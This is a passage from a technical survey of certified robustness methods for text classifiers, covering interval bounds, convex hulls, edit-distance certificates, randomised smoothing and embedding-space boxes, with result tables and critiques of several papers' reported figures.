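The IMDB experiments used three kinds of network: one that averages the word vectors, a convolutional network that scans short windows of text, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates an internal state. Other experiments used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Only the hypothesis could change. The proofs use interval propagation, with added rules for operations that image networks had not needed. For example, when an LSTM multiplies two bounded quantities, the minimum and maximum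 of the product are among the four products of their bounds.

The networks also had to be trained for provable robustness, by minimising a mixture of the ordinary loss and an upper bound on the worst loss anywhere in the boxes. The boxes started as single points and grew to full size during training. Starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points. An extra trainable layer transformed each word vector before the boxes were drawn, so that training could place synonyms close enough together to fit in a small box. Without this layer, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2 per cent certified accuracy on the development set.

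| Dataset | Network | Training | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| IMDB | Convolutional | With random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| IMDB | Convolutional | With interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB | Averaging | With interval bounds | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB | LSTM | With interval bounds | 64.7 | 63.0 |
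| SNLI | Averaging | Ordinary | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| SNLI | Averaging | With interval bounds | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| SNLI | Attention-based | With interval bounds | 73.7 | 72.4 |

Certified accuracy is the percentage of test texts that the classifier provably labels correctly under every permitted combination of substitutions. Because the proof is sound, this is a lower limit on the true percentage. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because the attack, a search that repeatedly combines promising substitutions, can miss errors. The true figure is therefore between 74.2 and 75.0 per cent for the convolutional network trained with interval bounds, and between 0.3 and 35.2 per cent for the one trained on random substitutions.

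The proofs took five seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the attack took more than three hours. Training with interval bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89 to 81 per cent on IMDB and from 83 to 79 per cent on SNLI, but it nearly eliminated errors that required many substitutions. Against the resulting convolutional network, the attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed.

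### Boxes and convex hulls

A box fits a handful of points loosely. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains the points and also contains the straight line between any two points in the region. For "good", "fine" and "decent" above, it is a triangle with 37.5 per cent of the area of the box. This ratio multiplies across word positions, so if all ten words of a sentence had synonyms arranged like this, the combined hull would have about 1/18,000 of the volume of the combined box.

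Hulls are also convenient for a verifier, because a linear function reaches its minimum over a hull at one of the original points. A verifier can therefore find exact limits for the first linear layer over a hull by trying the words one at a time. For example, the minimum sum of the two coordinates is 0.7 on the triangle, at "decent", and 0.6 on the box, at a corner where there is no word.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used this property to certify classifiers against synonym and character substitutions. They ran every variant with a single substitution through the first layer, recorded the smallest and largest value of each unit, and used ordinary intervals after that. To allow δ substitutions, they multiplied each variant's difference from the original by δ. With δ = 2 and two changes A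 and B, the scaled points are the original plus 2A and the original plus 2B. Their midpoint is the original plus both A and B, so the hull contains the sentence with both changes. This guarantee is sound too, but it limits the number of substitutions, whereas Jia and colleagues let every word change at once.

In 2021 Xinshuai Dong and colleagues used hulls for training instead of proof. Their method searches the hull of each word's synonyms for harmful points and trains the network on them. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compare this with training on boxes. On IMDB, a convolutional network trained on hulls scored 84.8 per cent on unaltered text and 74.0 to 75.5 per cent under three attacks. The same network trained on boxes scored 81.7 per cent on unaltered text and about 76 per cent under each attack. For a bidirectional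 LSTM, hull training scored 6.7 to 9.0 points higher on every measure. However, hull training provides no guarantee, since the search may miss the worst point.

In 2023 Yibin Wang and colleagues made the boxes smaller by training word vectors that place synonyms closer together, which tightens the interval bounds and keeps them sound.

### Deletions and programmable edits

In 2020 Johannes Welbl and colleagues applied interval bounds to word deletion, using the same premise-and-hypothesis task as Jia and colleagues. They proved for individual examples that the classifier does not become more confident when words are deleted. They did not require the label to stay constant, because deleting enough of a text ought to make a classifier less sure.

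*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) lets the user write the permitted edits as rules. For its training method, A3T, the user divides the rules into two groups. A3T covers one group with intervals and searches the other for harmful examples, so only the interval part bounds a whole set of texts. The interval part requires the network's first layer to be linear or convolutional, which excludes recurrent networks.

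Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni extended verification against programmable edits to LSTMs in 2021 with a verifier called ARC. As the LSTM reads a text, ARC computes boxes that contain every internal state the permitted edits could produce. These edits can include duplicating a word or removing a stop word (a very common word such as "the"), so they can change the text's length. The guarantee is sound, but according to Bouri and Saoud, ARC's performance falls significantly beyond two substitutions.

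### Certificates for edit distance

Typing errors include missing and extra letters as well as wrong ones. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain why boxes work badly for this distance. If any character can replace any other at any position, the box for each position must contain the whole alphabet, and the combined box contains every text of that length. Insertions and deletions are a further problem because they shift all later characters and change the number of input vectors.

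The 2024 workshop paper *Certified Robustness in NLP Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* introduced LipsLev. The method computes a Lipschitz constant G, an upper bound on how much one edit can change the classifier's margin, instead of constructing a region. If the margin is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.5, so the label cannot change. One run of the classifier gives the margin, and dividing it by G gives the number of edits that the proof covers.

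To find G, the method multiplies together a limit for each part of the network:

1. Replacing a character moves its vector by at most the largest distance between any two character vectors. Inserting or deleting one costs at most the length of the longest vector.
2. A convolutional layer can enlarge the change, because each character falls within several overlapping windows. The sum of the sizes of the layer's weight matrices limits this growth.
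3. The last layer adds up the results over all positions and computes the scores. Its limit is the size of the difference between the weights for the two classes.

The intermediate steps of the calculation need a distance between vector sequences of possibly different lengths. Abad Rocamora and colleagues align the two sequences, sum the norms of the differences between paired vectors and the norms of the unpaired vectors, and take the smallest total over all alignments. With a suitable norm and each character encoded as a one-hot vector, this equals the Levenshtein distance.

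G is far too large in an ordinary network. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, one network reached 87.2 per cent accuracy with a G of about 129, and the method could not certify any sentences. Dividing each layer by its own limit keeps G at or below 1, but in the same experiment accuracy fell to 66.6 per cent and verified accuracy was 7.2 per cent.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LipsLev with brute force, which runs the classifier on every text within one edit of the original, and with an adaptation of Huang and colleagues' interval method. For each dataset, the table gives the network with the highest LipsLev result for one edit. All figures are percentages of test texts. Fake-News includes only 50 texts because the slower methods took so long.

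| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered text | Brute force, one edit | Intervals, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

All three methods give sound guarantees, and brute force is exact. For one edit, brute force tries up to 85,686 variants of an AG News text and takes about 29 seconds on average, while LipsLev takes a hundredth of a second. The main benefit of LipsLev here is speed, but it fails to verify many robust texts. For two edits, brute force becomes impractical and the interval method does not apply, so LipsLev is the only one of the three that works.

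These results come from networks with a single convolutional layer. They are harder to extend to transformers, the architecture behind BERT and most current language models, because transformers usually group characters into larger units, and one edit can change the grouping. Transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant, so G does not exist unless one changes the architecture or considers only nearby inputs.

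### Growth bound matrices and S-GBT

A single G treats all inputs as equally influential. Bouri and Saoud use a separate limit for each pair of an input coordinate j and an output i. The entry Mᵢⱼ of their growth bound matrix is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input j, anywhere in the permitted range. If the inputs change by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, output i changes by at most

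Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

For example, with limits of 2 and 0.5 and changes of 0.1 and 0.4, the output moves by at most 0.4. Training adds the sum of all entries to the loss to make the network less sensitive to changes in its input. This sum fell from about 10,475 to 4,010 in a convolutional network for IMDB.

The inequality is sound, but the accuracies that Bouri and Saoud report are not certified. Their "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is the accuracy under one attack, PSO, and two other attacks reduced the same convolutional network's accuracy to about 76%. To certify a text, they would have needed to put the possible changes in its word vectors into the inequality and check that the predicted class still scores highest, and they report no such results. For LSTMs, the matrix covers only the last step in each reading direction. It treats the state left by the earlier words as a separate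 input, so it does not bound how much those words can affect the label.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes themselves change. If Tᵢⱼₖ limits the curvature of output i in inputs j and k, they bound the change in the output by

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

This bound is sound, but for a given network it can never be tighter than the earlier one, because the first sum is a valid bound by itself and the second cannot be negative. Any benefit must therefore come from the extra term's effect on training. Using the actual slopes at the original text instead of M could have made the bound tighter.

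The evidence for that benefit is weak. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7 per cent "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, compared with 67.3 per cent for the growth bound matrix. Again, both figures are accuracies under the PSO attack. The new figure counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, whereas the older one comes from a random sample of all test texts. The new network classifies only 63.3 per cent of unaltered texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack over all texts is about 57 per cent, which is lower than the older result.

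### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT, because the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It runs the original classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. This voting procedure is a new, smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original.

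A common alteration is to hide most of the words. Suppose a text has n words and each random version keeps s of them. If someone changes d words, the versions that hide all d of those positions look exactly as they did before. Writing C(n, s) for the number of ways to choose s positions out of n, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

If a classifier labels a 20-word text by a vote over versions that each keep two words, changing three words can shift the vote by at most 28 percentage points, and changing four by at most 37. If one of two labels gets 85 per cent of the votes, it keeps its majority after any three changes but could lose it after four, so the certificate covers three words. If each version kept ten words, changing one word could shift half the votes, so even a unanimous vote would not give a certificate. The classifier therefore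 has to label each version from very little of the text.

There are usually too many possible versions to count every vote, so the method estimates the shares from a sample. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and at a confidence level of 95 per cent the procedure can issue a false certificate up to 5 per cent of the time. The protection also depends on using the voting procedure in deployment, which requires many runs of the classifier for each text.

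Smoothing can cover changes that word boxes cannot. *Text-CRS* (2023) certifies against deleting and reordering words together, with separate limits on the number of deletions and how far the words move. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* smooths a network's internal representation of the text and reports certified accuracies of 76.45 per cent on IMDB and 90.58 per cent on Yelp reviews. It also shows that SAFER, an earlier method that replaces words with random synonyms, gained some robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered text from 96 to 82 per cent.

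*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then creates 1,000 versions with random synonyms, groups them by similarity, and counts votes only from the largest group. The paper reports results at 95 per cent confidence as average certified radii, the average number of changed words that a certificate covers. RanMASK hides words without replacing them, and SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill in the hidden words.

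| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K (mathematical word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT's certificates are weaker than the confidence level suggests. They cover changes to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the full text and may affect which words survive the shortening. The method also multiplies Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which should reflect the worst possible change. Wang and colleagues assume that two events are independent and set γ approximately equal to the winning label's share of the vote, rather than bounding it. In the 20-word example, this would raise the certificate from three words to four without any new evidence about the classifier.

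Replacing hidden words with synonyms can also invalidate the proof, which requires a text and its altered version to become identical once the changed words are hidden. This holds if the replacements depend only on the words that remain visible, but a synonym depends on the hidden word and may change if the attacker has changed that word. The figures in the table are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees, even statistical ones.

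### Wrong substitutes and missing rephrasings

All of these guarantees depend on the permitted changes preserving the correct label. Jia and colleagues relied on a finding by Alzantot and colleagues that people usually gave the attacked texts their original labels. But people can read only a tiny sample of 10³¹ variants, and small shifts in meaning can add up. In one review, the attack changed 15 words, turning "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". Both are unfavourable, but the tone has changed. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the description of an airline's response to delayed flights changes from "thoughtful" to "polite", which could be weaker praise or none.

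If a substitution changes the correct label, a proof that the classifier's label stays the same guarantees an error, as with the digits that people altered by hand. Certified accuracy counts this as a success because the evaluation assigns every variant the original's label. Edit distance has the same weakness. Changing one character turns "not funny" into "now funny", and a classifier certified for one edit around either phrase must give both the same label.

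The lists also limit which attackers the guarantee covers. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified methods assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. In their comparison of defences for BERT on IMDB, the TextFooler attack, which chooses its own substitutes, reduced accuracy to 9.5 per cent with SAFER and 10.3 per cent with no defence. The comparison does not show how much of SAFER's loss of accuracy was due to words outside its lists, but certified protection against one list does not guarantee protection against another attacker.

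Most paraphrases of a sentence fall outside these regions, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska objected. The 9,765,625 word-substitution variants of a ten-word sentence all have ten words, and one or two character edits rarely produce a paraphrase. Programmable edits and *Text-CRS* allow some changes of length or order, but the user has to specify the kind of change in advance, and a paraphrase can change the wording in any way that keeps the meaning.

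Word boxes also require each word to have its own vector, independent of the other words in the text. With a sentence encoder such as Sentence-BERT, replacing one word can change every coordinate of the embedding, and the change depends on all the other words, so a region cannot be built one word at a time.

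## Regions built around whole sentences

Casadio and colleagues alter a whole sentence in several ways, embed every version, and draw one box around the resulting vectors. The method works with any sentence encoder because it uses only the encoder's outputs. It can also cover rephrasings of the original sentence, even if their length or word order differs.

### From one sentence to one box

Casadio and colleagues build a semantic region in three steps:

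1. Take a sentence s₀ of the required class and generate b altered versions, s₁ to s_b.
2. Embed all b + 1 sentences.
3. Record the smallest and largest value in each coordinate j:

lⱼ = min E(sᵢ)ⱼ  and  uⱼ = max E(sᵢ)ⱼ,  over i = 0, 1, …, b.

The region is the box with these limits. For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six versions of it made by word changes give seven embeddings and one box. Repeating this for every positive sentence gives 3,400 boxes for R-U-A-Robot and 989 for the medical data, one for each medical query in the training set.

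An ε-cube is the special case with lⱼ = E(s₀)ⱼ − ε and uⱼ = E(s₀)ⱼ + ε. The same formula produces the cube when applied to two of its opposite corners instead of to embedded sentences. A cube has the same width in every coordinate, whereas a semantic region is wide only in the coordinates where the alterations changed the embedding.

The formula resembles the one for word boxes, but it guarantees much less about which sentences are inside. A word box contains every combination of permitted substitutions by construction, which can mean millions of sentences. Here only the b + 1 embedded sentences are certain to be inside. A sentence that combines two of the changes, such as a repeated word and a past tense, may fall outside, because the effects of two changes on an embedding don't simply add up. Any other sentences in the box are there by chance, or because the encoder places similar sentences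 close together.

### The alterations

The character and word changes follow rules that Milad Moradi and Matthias Samwald published in 2021 to imitate typing errors and similar noise. The rules apply at random places and do not search for changes that would fool a classifier. In the table, the character examples start from "Are you a robot?" and the word examples from "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"

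| Level | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Insert a character | Are yovu a robot? |
| Character | Delete a character | Are you a robt? |
| Character | Replace a character with a neighbour on the keyboard | Are you a ronot? |
| Character | Swap two adjacent characters | Are you a rboot? |
| Character | Repeat a character | Arre you a robot? |
| Word | Delete a word | Can u tell if you are a chatbot? |
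| Word | Repeat a word | Can can u tell me if you are a chatbot? |
| Word | Negate a verb | Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot? |
| Word | Switch a verb between singular and plural | Can u tell me if you is a chatbot? |
| Word | Reorder neighbouring words | Can u tell me if you are chatbot a? |
| Word | Put a verb in the past tense | Can u tell me if you were a chatbot? |

Character changes affect only words of three or more characters, and never a word's first or last character. Casadio and colleagues excluded capitalisation changes, which do not change the embedding, and left synonyms to the programs that rephrase whole sentences. For the medical data, they also excluded negation, because it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", and verb changes, because several of the queries have no verb.

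Two language models supply the sentence-level alterations. Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of related sentences, generates controlled variations of a sentence, which need not be paraphrases. Vicuna is a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, made by further training Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that users had shared. The team asked it to rephrase each sentence five times. For "How long will I be contagious?" it produced "Will I be contagious for long?" and "How many years will I be contagious?" The second version presupposes an illness that lasts for years, so a rephrasing can change the meaning even when it keeps the topic.

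In the first experiments, each box enclosed alterations at only one level. Character-level boxes covered either all five character changes or just one, such as swaps. The team built word-level boxes only for R-U-A-Robot and Polyjuice boxes only for the medical data. Later it replaced Polyjuice with Vicuna and mixed all three levels, generating 16 altered versions of each sentence, so each box enclosed up to 17 embeddings.

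### Boxes, zonotopes and convex hulls

A box is one of several shapes that can enclose a set of embeddings. To compare these shapes, suppose an encoder outputs only two coordinates and places four sentences of the required class at (0, 0), (1, 1.2), (1.2, 1) and (3, 3), and a sentence of the other class at (0.5, 2.5).

The four points lie close to a diagonal line, so an axis-aligned box fits them badly. The box spans 0 to 3 in both coordinates, so it has an area of 9 and contains the unwanted point. The convex hull is a thin kite that has an area of 0.6 and excludes that point.

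The zonotopes that some verifiers use to track values inside a network can also serve as input regions. Each shared unknown multiplies a vector, called a generator, and the products are added to the centre. In the example, the centre (1.5, 1.5) and the generators (0.6, 0.5), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6) give a hexagon with an area of 0.76 that contains all four wanted points and excludes the unwanted one. The hexagon is larger than the hull because a zonotope must look the same after a half-turn about its centre.

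| Shape | Area in the example | Growth of construction cost | Verifier support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.6 | p^(m/2), for p points in m dimensions | Not tested, because of the cost |
| Zonotope | 0.76 | m·p, for p generators | Few tools, including CORA |
| Upright box | 9 | m | All tools |

The estimates of computation come from Casadio and colleagues. For seven points in 30 dimensions, the formula for the hull gives 7¹⁵, or nearly five trillion. The estimate for a box counts only its limits. Finding those limits also requires reading every coordinate of every point, which is only 210 numbers for seven points.

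The formula for the hull measures the work of listing its flat faces, but a verifier does not always need them. Huang and colleagues found exact limits for the first layer over a hull from the original points alone. A tool that accepts only boxes can also check zonotopes, because a zonotope is the result of applying a linear layer to the cube of all permitted values of its unknowns. An engineer can put this layer in front of the classifier and run the verifier on the cube, though each region then needs a slightly different network.

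A tighter shape should be easier to verify, and the one direct comparison supports this. On regions built from Polyjuice's versions of medical queries, CORA verified 56 per cent of the zonotopes and 29 per cent of the boxes. But α,β-CROWN, which can split a problem into smaller ones, verified 88 per cent of the boxes, so the verifier mattered more than the shape.

Casadio and colleagues describe the convex hull as the ideal shape, but it would be too tight for a single sentence and its variants. Just as any three points in a room lie on a flat sheet, seven points in 30 dimensions lie within a flat space of at most six dimensions, so their hull has no volume in the full space. A new sentence would be inside the hull only if its embedding fell exactly on that flat space, which is very unlikely unless it coincides with one of the seven. A box usually has some width in all 30 coordinates. The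 extra space makes the box harder to verify but gives it a chance of containing unlisted sentences.

### One box for a whole class

A geometric region uses only the positions of embeddings already in the dataset, so it requires no altered sentences. ε-cubes are the usual kind. At the other extreme, a single box encloses all the positive sentences. For R-U-A-Robot, this box also contained some negative sentences, as the upright box did in the earlier example.

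Casadio and colleagues remove these by shrinking the box. For each unwanted sentence still inside, their algorithm does the following:

1. In each coordinate, find which of the two limits is nearer to the unwanted embedding.
2. Count how many wanted sentences the box would lose if that limit moved just past the unwanted embedding.
3. Move the limit in the coordinate where the loss is smallest.

In the example, the unwanted point (0.5, 2.5) is nearer to the lower limit of the first coordinate and the upper limit of the second. Raising the lower limit to just above 0.5 also removes the wanted point (0, 0). Reducing the upper limit to just below 2.5 also removes (3, 3). Either way, the box loses one of its four sentences and keeps an area of about 7.5.

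The shrunken box ends right next to the last sentence it excludes. The team warns that altered versions of that sentence may remain inside the box. If the network labels them correctly, the region cannot pass verification, because the property requires the opposite label. The same problem arises even without altered versions. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so if it labels the excluded sentence correctly, it gives the same label to the points right next to it, some of which are in the box. A more accurate classifier is therefore more likely to fail on this region. The verifier did not prove the property for the shrunken box on either dataset.

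There may also be a rounding problem. According to the paper, a limit moves past the unwanted embedding by e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In floating-point arithmetic, adding a number this small to a coordinate such as 0.5 gives exactly 0.5. Unless the code uses a different value or excludes the limit itself from the box, the unwanted embedding stays on the box's boundary.

### Several boxes from clusters

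Clustering replaces the one large box with several smaller ones, one for each group of embeddings. The team uses k-means, which divides the embeddings into k groups by repeatedly assigning each embedding to the nearest group centre and then moving each centre to the average of its group. In the example, with k = 2, the three points nearest the origin form one group and (3, 3) forms the other. The first box has an area of 1.44, and neither box contains the unwanted point, but the second box is a single point.

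Casadio and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 250 clusters. With 250, each box enclosed an average of about 14 R-U-A-Robot sentences or four medical queries. Clustering often kept all the unwanted sentences out of the boxes but could not guarantee it, so the team combined clustering with shrinking.

Kezins and colleagues took a similar approach to the harmful prompts that a guardrail classifier should catch. One box around all of them enclosed too much, even after the researchers aligned it with the data. They then grouped the prompts with HDBSCAN, which finds dense areas without needing the number of groups in advance, and drew a tight box around each group. Their third description used Gaussian mixtures, which represent the embeddings as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Changing the permitted shapes of the clouds made the description tighter or broader.

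One unusual sentence can greatly stretch a box defined by minimum and maximum values. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) instead defines a region for each class from the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, using image embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space. A single outlier affects the mean and standard deviation less, but the region may leave out some known members of the class. The properties tested in that study could not be proved, and the violations became much stronger as the regions grew.

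### Rotation

The upright box in the example is large because the sentences lie along a diagonal while the sides of the box follow the axes. Turning the data can fix this without discarding any sentence. Casadio and colleagues find the angle with singular value decomposition. They write the embeddings as a matrix X, with one sentence per row, and factor it:

X = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the embeddings extend along them from the origin. Multiplying X by V gives every sentence new coordinates along these directions without changing the distances between sentences.

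For the four wanted points, the first direction is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and the second is (−1, 1)/√2, so the axes rotate by 45 degrees. A point (x, y) gets the new coordinates (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2.

| Original point | After rotation |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1.2) | (1.56, 0.14) |
| (1.2, 1) | (1.56, −0.14) |
| (3, 3) | (4.24, 0) |
| Unwanted: (0.5, 2.5) | (2.12, 1.41) |

The new box is 4.24 long and 0.28 wide, so its area is 1.2 instead of 9. The unwanted point is well outside, because its second coordinate is 1.41 and the box ends at 0.14. All four wanted sentences remain inside. The box is still twice the size of the convex hull, but any verifier can process it.

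Rotation can make the box larger. The corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), fit an upright box with an area of 1. Singular value decomposition again aligns the box with the diagonal, which increases the area to 2, because the method follows the overall spread of the points and does not search for the smallest box.

The team rotates the data instead of the box because verifiers are designed for boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The classifier takes the rotated embeddings as input, so all the boxes it is checked on share one rotation. A rotation that suits the class as a whole may fit the variants of a particular sentence poorly. Giving each sentence its own rotation would require an extra linear layer for each region, as with zonotopes.

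### From 384 coordinates to 30

In *ANTONIO*, Casadio and colleagues describe the program that reduces the embeddings to 30 numbers. It embeds each sentence, rotates the data, and applies principal component analysis (PCA). If e is an embedding and ē is the average embedding, PCA computes

z = P(e − ē),

where the 30 rows of P are the directions that PCA keeps. The team's reasons for doing this are that it speeds up training and verification and makes the verifier's bounds less loose. It also reduces the number of weights in the classifier's first layer from 49,152 to 3,840. Both the rotation and the reduction are optional, and users can replace them with other steps.

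The proof does not cover the reduction. *safeNLP*, the team's public repository for the competition benchmark, lists embedding, reduction and rotation as pre-processing. The network file given to the verifier takes 30 inputs, and the boxes bound those 30 numbers.

Leaving out the reduction is less serious than leaving out the encoder, because the reduction is a fixed linear formula. Apart from rounding, a proof for a 30-dimensional box also holds for every 384-dimensional vector that the formula maps into the box, whatever its values in the 354 discarded directions. But two sentences whose embeddings differ only in those directions give the classifier the same input, so no classifier trained on the 30 numbers could tell them apart, even if they belonged to different classes.

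The order of the steps affects what rotation contributes. PCA finds the same directions relative to the data whether or not the data is rotated first. If rotation comes first, as in the description of *ANTONIO*, it therefore doesn't change the final coordinates, except possibly their signs. *safeNLP* lists PCA first. The axes are then already aligned with the spread of the data, and a further rotation makes a real difference only if it is computed from a different set of sentences, such as the positive class alone. That would fit the purpose stated in *NLP Verification*, which is to align the boxes with the class they should contain. But some of the benefit attributed to rotation may come from PCA.

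### Local and global boxes

Flinkow and colleagues place these regions in a more general framework, which covers properties of the form

for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

P describes the permitted inputs, f is the network, and Q is the requirement on its output. P consists of conditions lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ with constant limits, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A single condition defines a box that is restricted in coordinate i and has default limits, usually taken from the data, in every other coordinate. "And" takes the intersection of two boxes, which is another box unless it is empty. "Or" takes their union and "not" takes everything outside a box, but neither result is usually a box.

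A global box has fixed limits that do not depend on any example. For the aircraft system ACAS Xu, the condition that an intruder is distant and much slower becomes three limits: a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second, and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second. The two input angles keep their full range. A local box has limits relative to a particular example, such as an ε-cube around an image, cut off where a pixel's brightness would fall below 0 or rise above 1. The framework's software stores a lower and an upper limit for every coordinate alongside each training example, so each example can have a box of a different shape.

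In these terms, the box around a sentence and its altered versions is local, and the box around a whole class is global. A set of 3,400 sentence boxes is joined by "or", so a verifier can check one box at a time. Flinkow and colleagues tested the framework on handwritten digits and a drone controller, so their experiments do not show how well it works for text. In the aircraft example, an engineer can choose limits from the meaning of each input, because distance and speed are physical quantities. No single coordinate of a sentence embedding has an agreed meaning, so the limits for text have to come from example sentences.

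Constant limits also cannot express some natural conditions. The drone should follow a sloping line, so its acceptable height depends on its horizontal position. "Above the line" is a half-space with a slanted boundary, which no box can represent exactly. The same applies to text if the boundary between two groups of sentences runs diagonally across the coordinates. A rotation can align a box with one such boundary, but not with several at different angles.

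## Proving a region versus covering new sentences

A proof applies to a user's sentence only if its embedding falls inside a proved region. Smaller regions are easier to prove but contain fewer sentences. Casadio and colleagues measured this trade-off for ε-cubes, whole-class boxes and two kinds of semantic region.

### Two percentages

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the regions, each with a required label. Set Vᵢ = 1 if the verifier proves that every point of Sᵢ gets its label, and Vᵢ = 0 otherwise. Then

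verifiability = 100 · (V₁ + … + Vₙ) / n.

Now take a finite set T of embeddings of new sentences that ought to get the same label. With bars for the number of elements in a set,

generalisability = 100 · |T ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)| / |T|.

A new sentence counts once if it falls in any region, even one built around a different original sentence. The classifier does not appear in the second formula, so retraining it cannot change generalisability unless the count includes only proved regions.

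Verifiability and generalisability alone do not determine the percentage of new sentences that have a guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves one region out of four, and five of ten new sentences fall inside the four regions. Verifiability is then 25 per cent and generalisability 50 per cent. The proved region might contain all five of those sentences or none of them, so the percentage with a guarantee could be anywhere from 0 to 50.

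The results also depend on T, which Casadio and colleagues generated by altering the positive sentences again, applying each kind of alteration four times at random places. They used the 11 character and word changes for R-U-A-Robot and added Polyjuice for the medical data. This produced 144,500 new sentences for R-U-A-Robot and 11,209 for Medical. The Medical total is oddly small, because four applications of 12 changes would give 48 versions of each of the 989 queries, and the total is only about 11 per query. The team either discarded many versions or followed a different procedure from the one it describes.

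### The baseline classifier

The experiments use the small network described at the start (30 inputs, 128 hidden units and two outputs). It correctly labels about 94 per cent of the test sentences in both datasets. The team trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples, and gave it no robustness training.

The network's mistakes limit what any verifier can prove. A region around a misclassified sentence contains a counterexample, the sentence itself. A semantic region is more demanding, because the network must also classify every altered version of the sentence correctly. In a later experiment, the baseline network recognised 91 per cent of the positive test sentences in R-U-A-Robot but only 72 per cent of the altered ones. For Medical, the figures were 93 and 90 per cent. Many R-U-A-Robot regions therefore probably fail because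 the network misclassifies some point inside them, which a better verifier would not change.

### Volume in 30 dimensions

The volume of a box is the product of its sides. An ε-cube has sides of length 2ε, so in 30 dimensions

- ε = 0.05 gives 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰, and
- ε = 0.005 gives 0.01³⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰.

Dividing the cube's side by ten divides its volume by 10³⁰. Volumes like these are hard to interpret, so the table also gives the side of a cube with the same volume (its thirtieth root).

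| Regions | Average volume, R-U-A-Robot | Side of equal cube | Average volume, Medical | Side of equal cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.01 |
| ε-cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 |
| Semantic, word changes | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 | – | – |
| Semantic, Polyjuice | – | – | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.12 |
| 250 clusters | 6.4 × 10⁻²² | 0.20 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.22 |
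| 50 clusters | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.29 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.34 |
| Whole class, shrunk | 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.46 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.52 |

The whole-class box for R-U-A-Robot has nearly 10²⁰ times the volume of an average word-change region, but its sides are less than five times as long. Small differences in side length produce enormous differences in volume, so a ratio of volumes exaggerates how much two regions differ.

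The number of R-U-A-Robot regions is uncertain. The paper reports 3,400, one for each positive sentence, but dividing its total volumes by its average volumes gives 2,890. That is 85 per cent of 3,400, the share that the standard split assigns to training and validation, so the team probably left out the test sentences. The discrepancy does not affect the percentages below.

### The trade-off for cubes and class boxes

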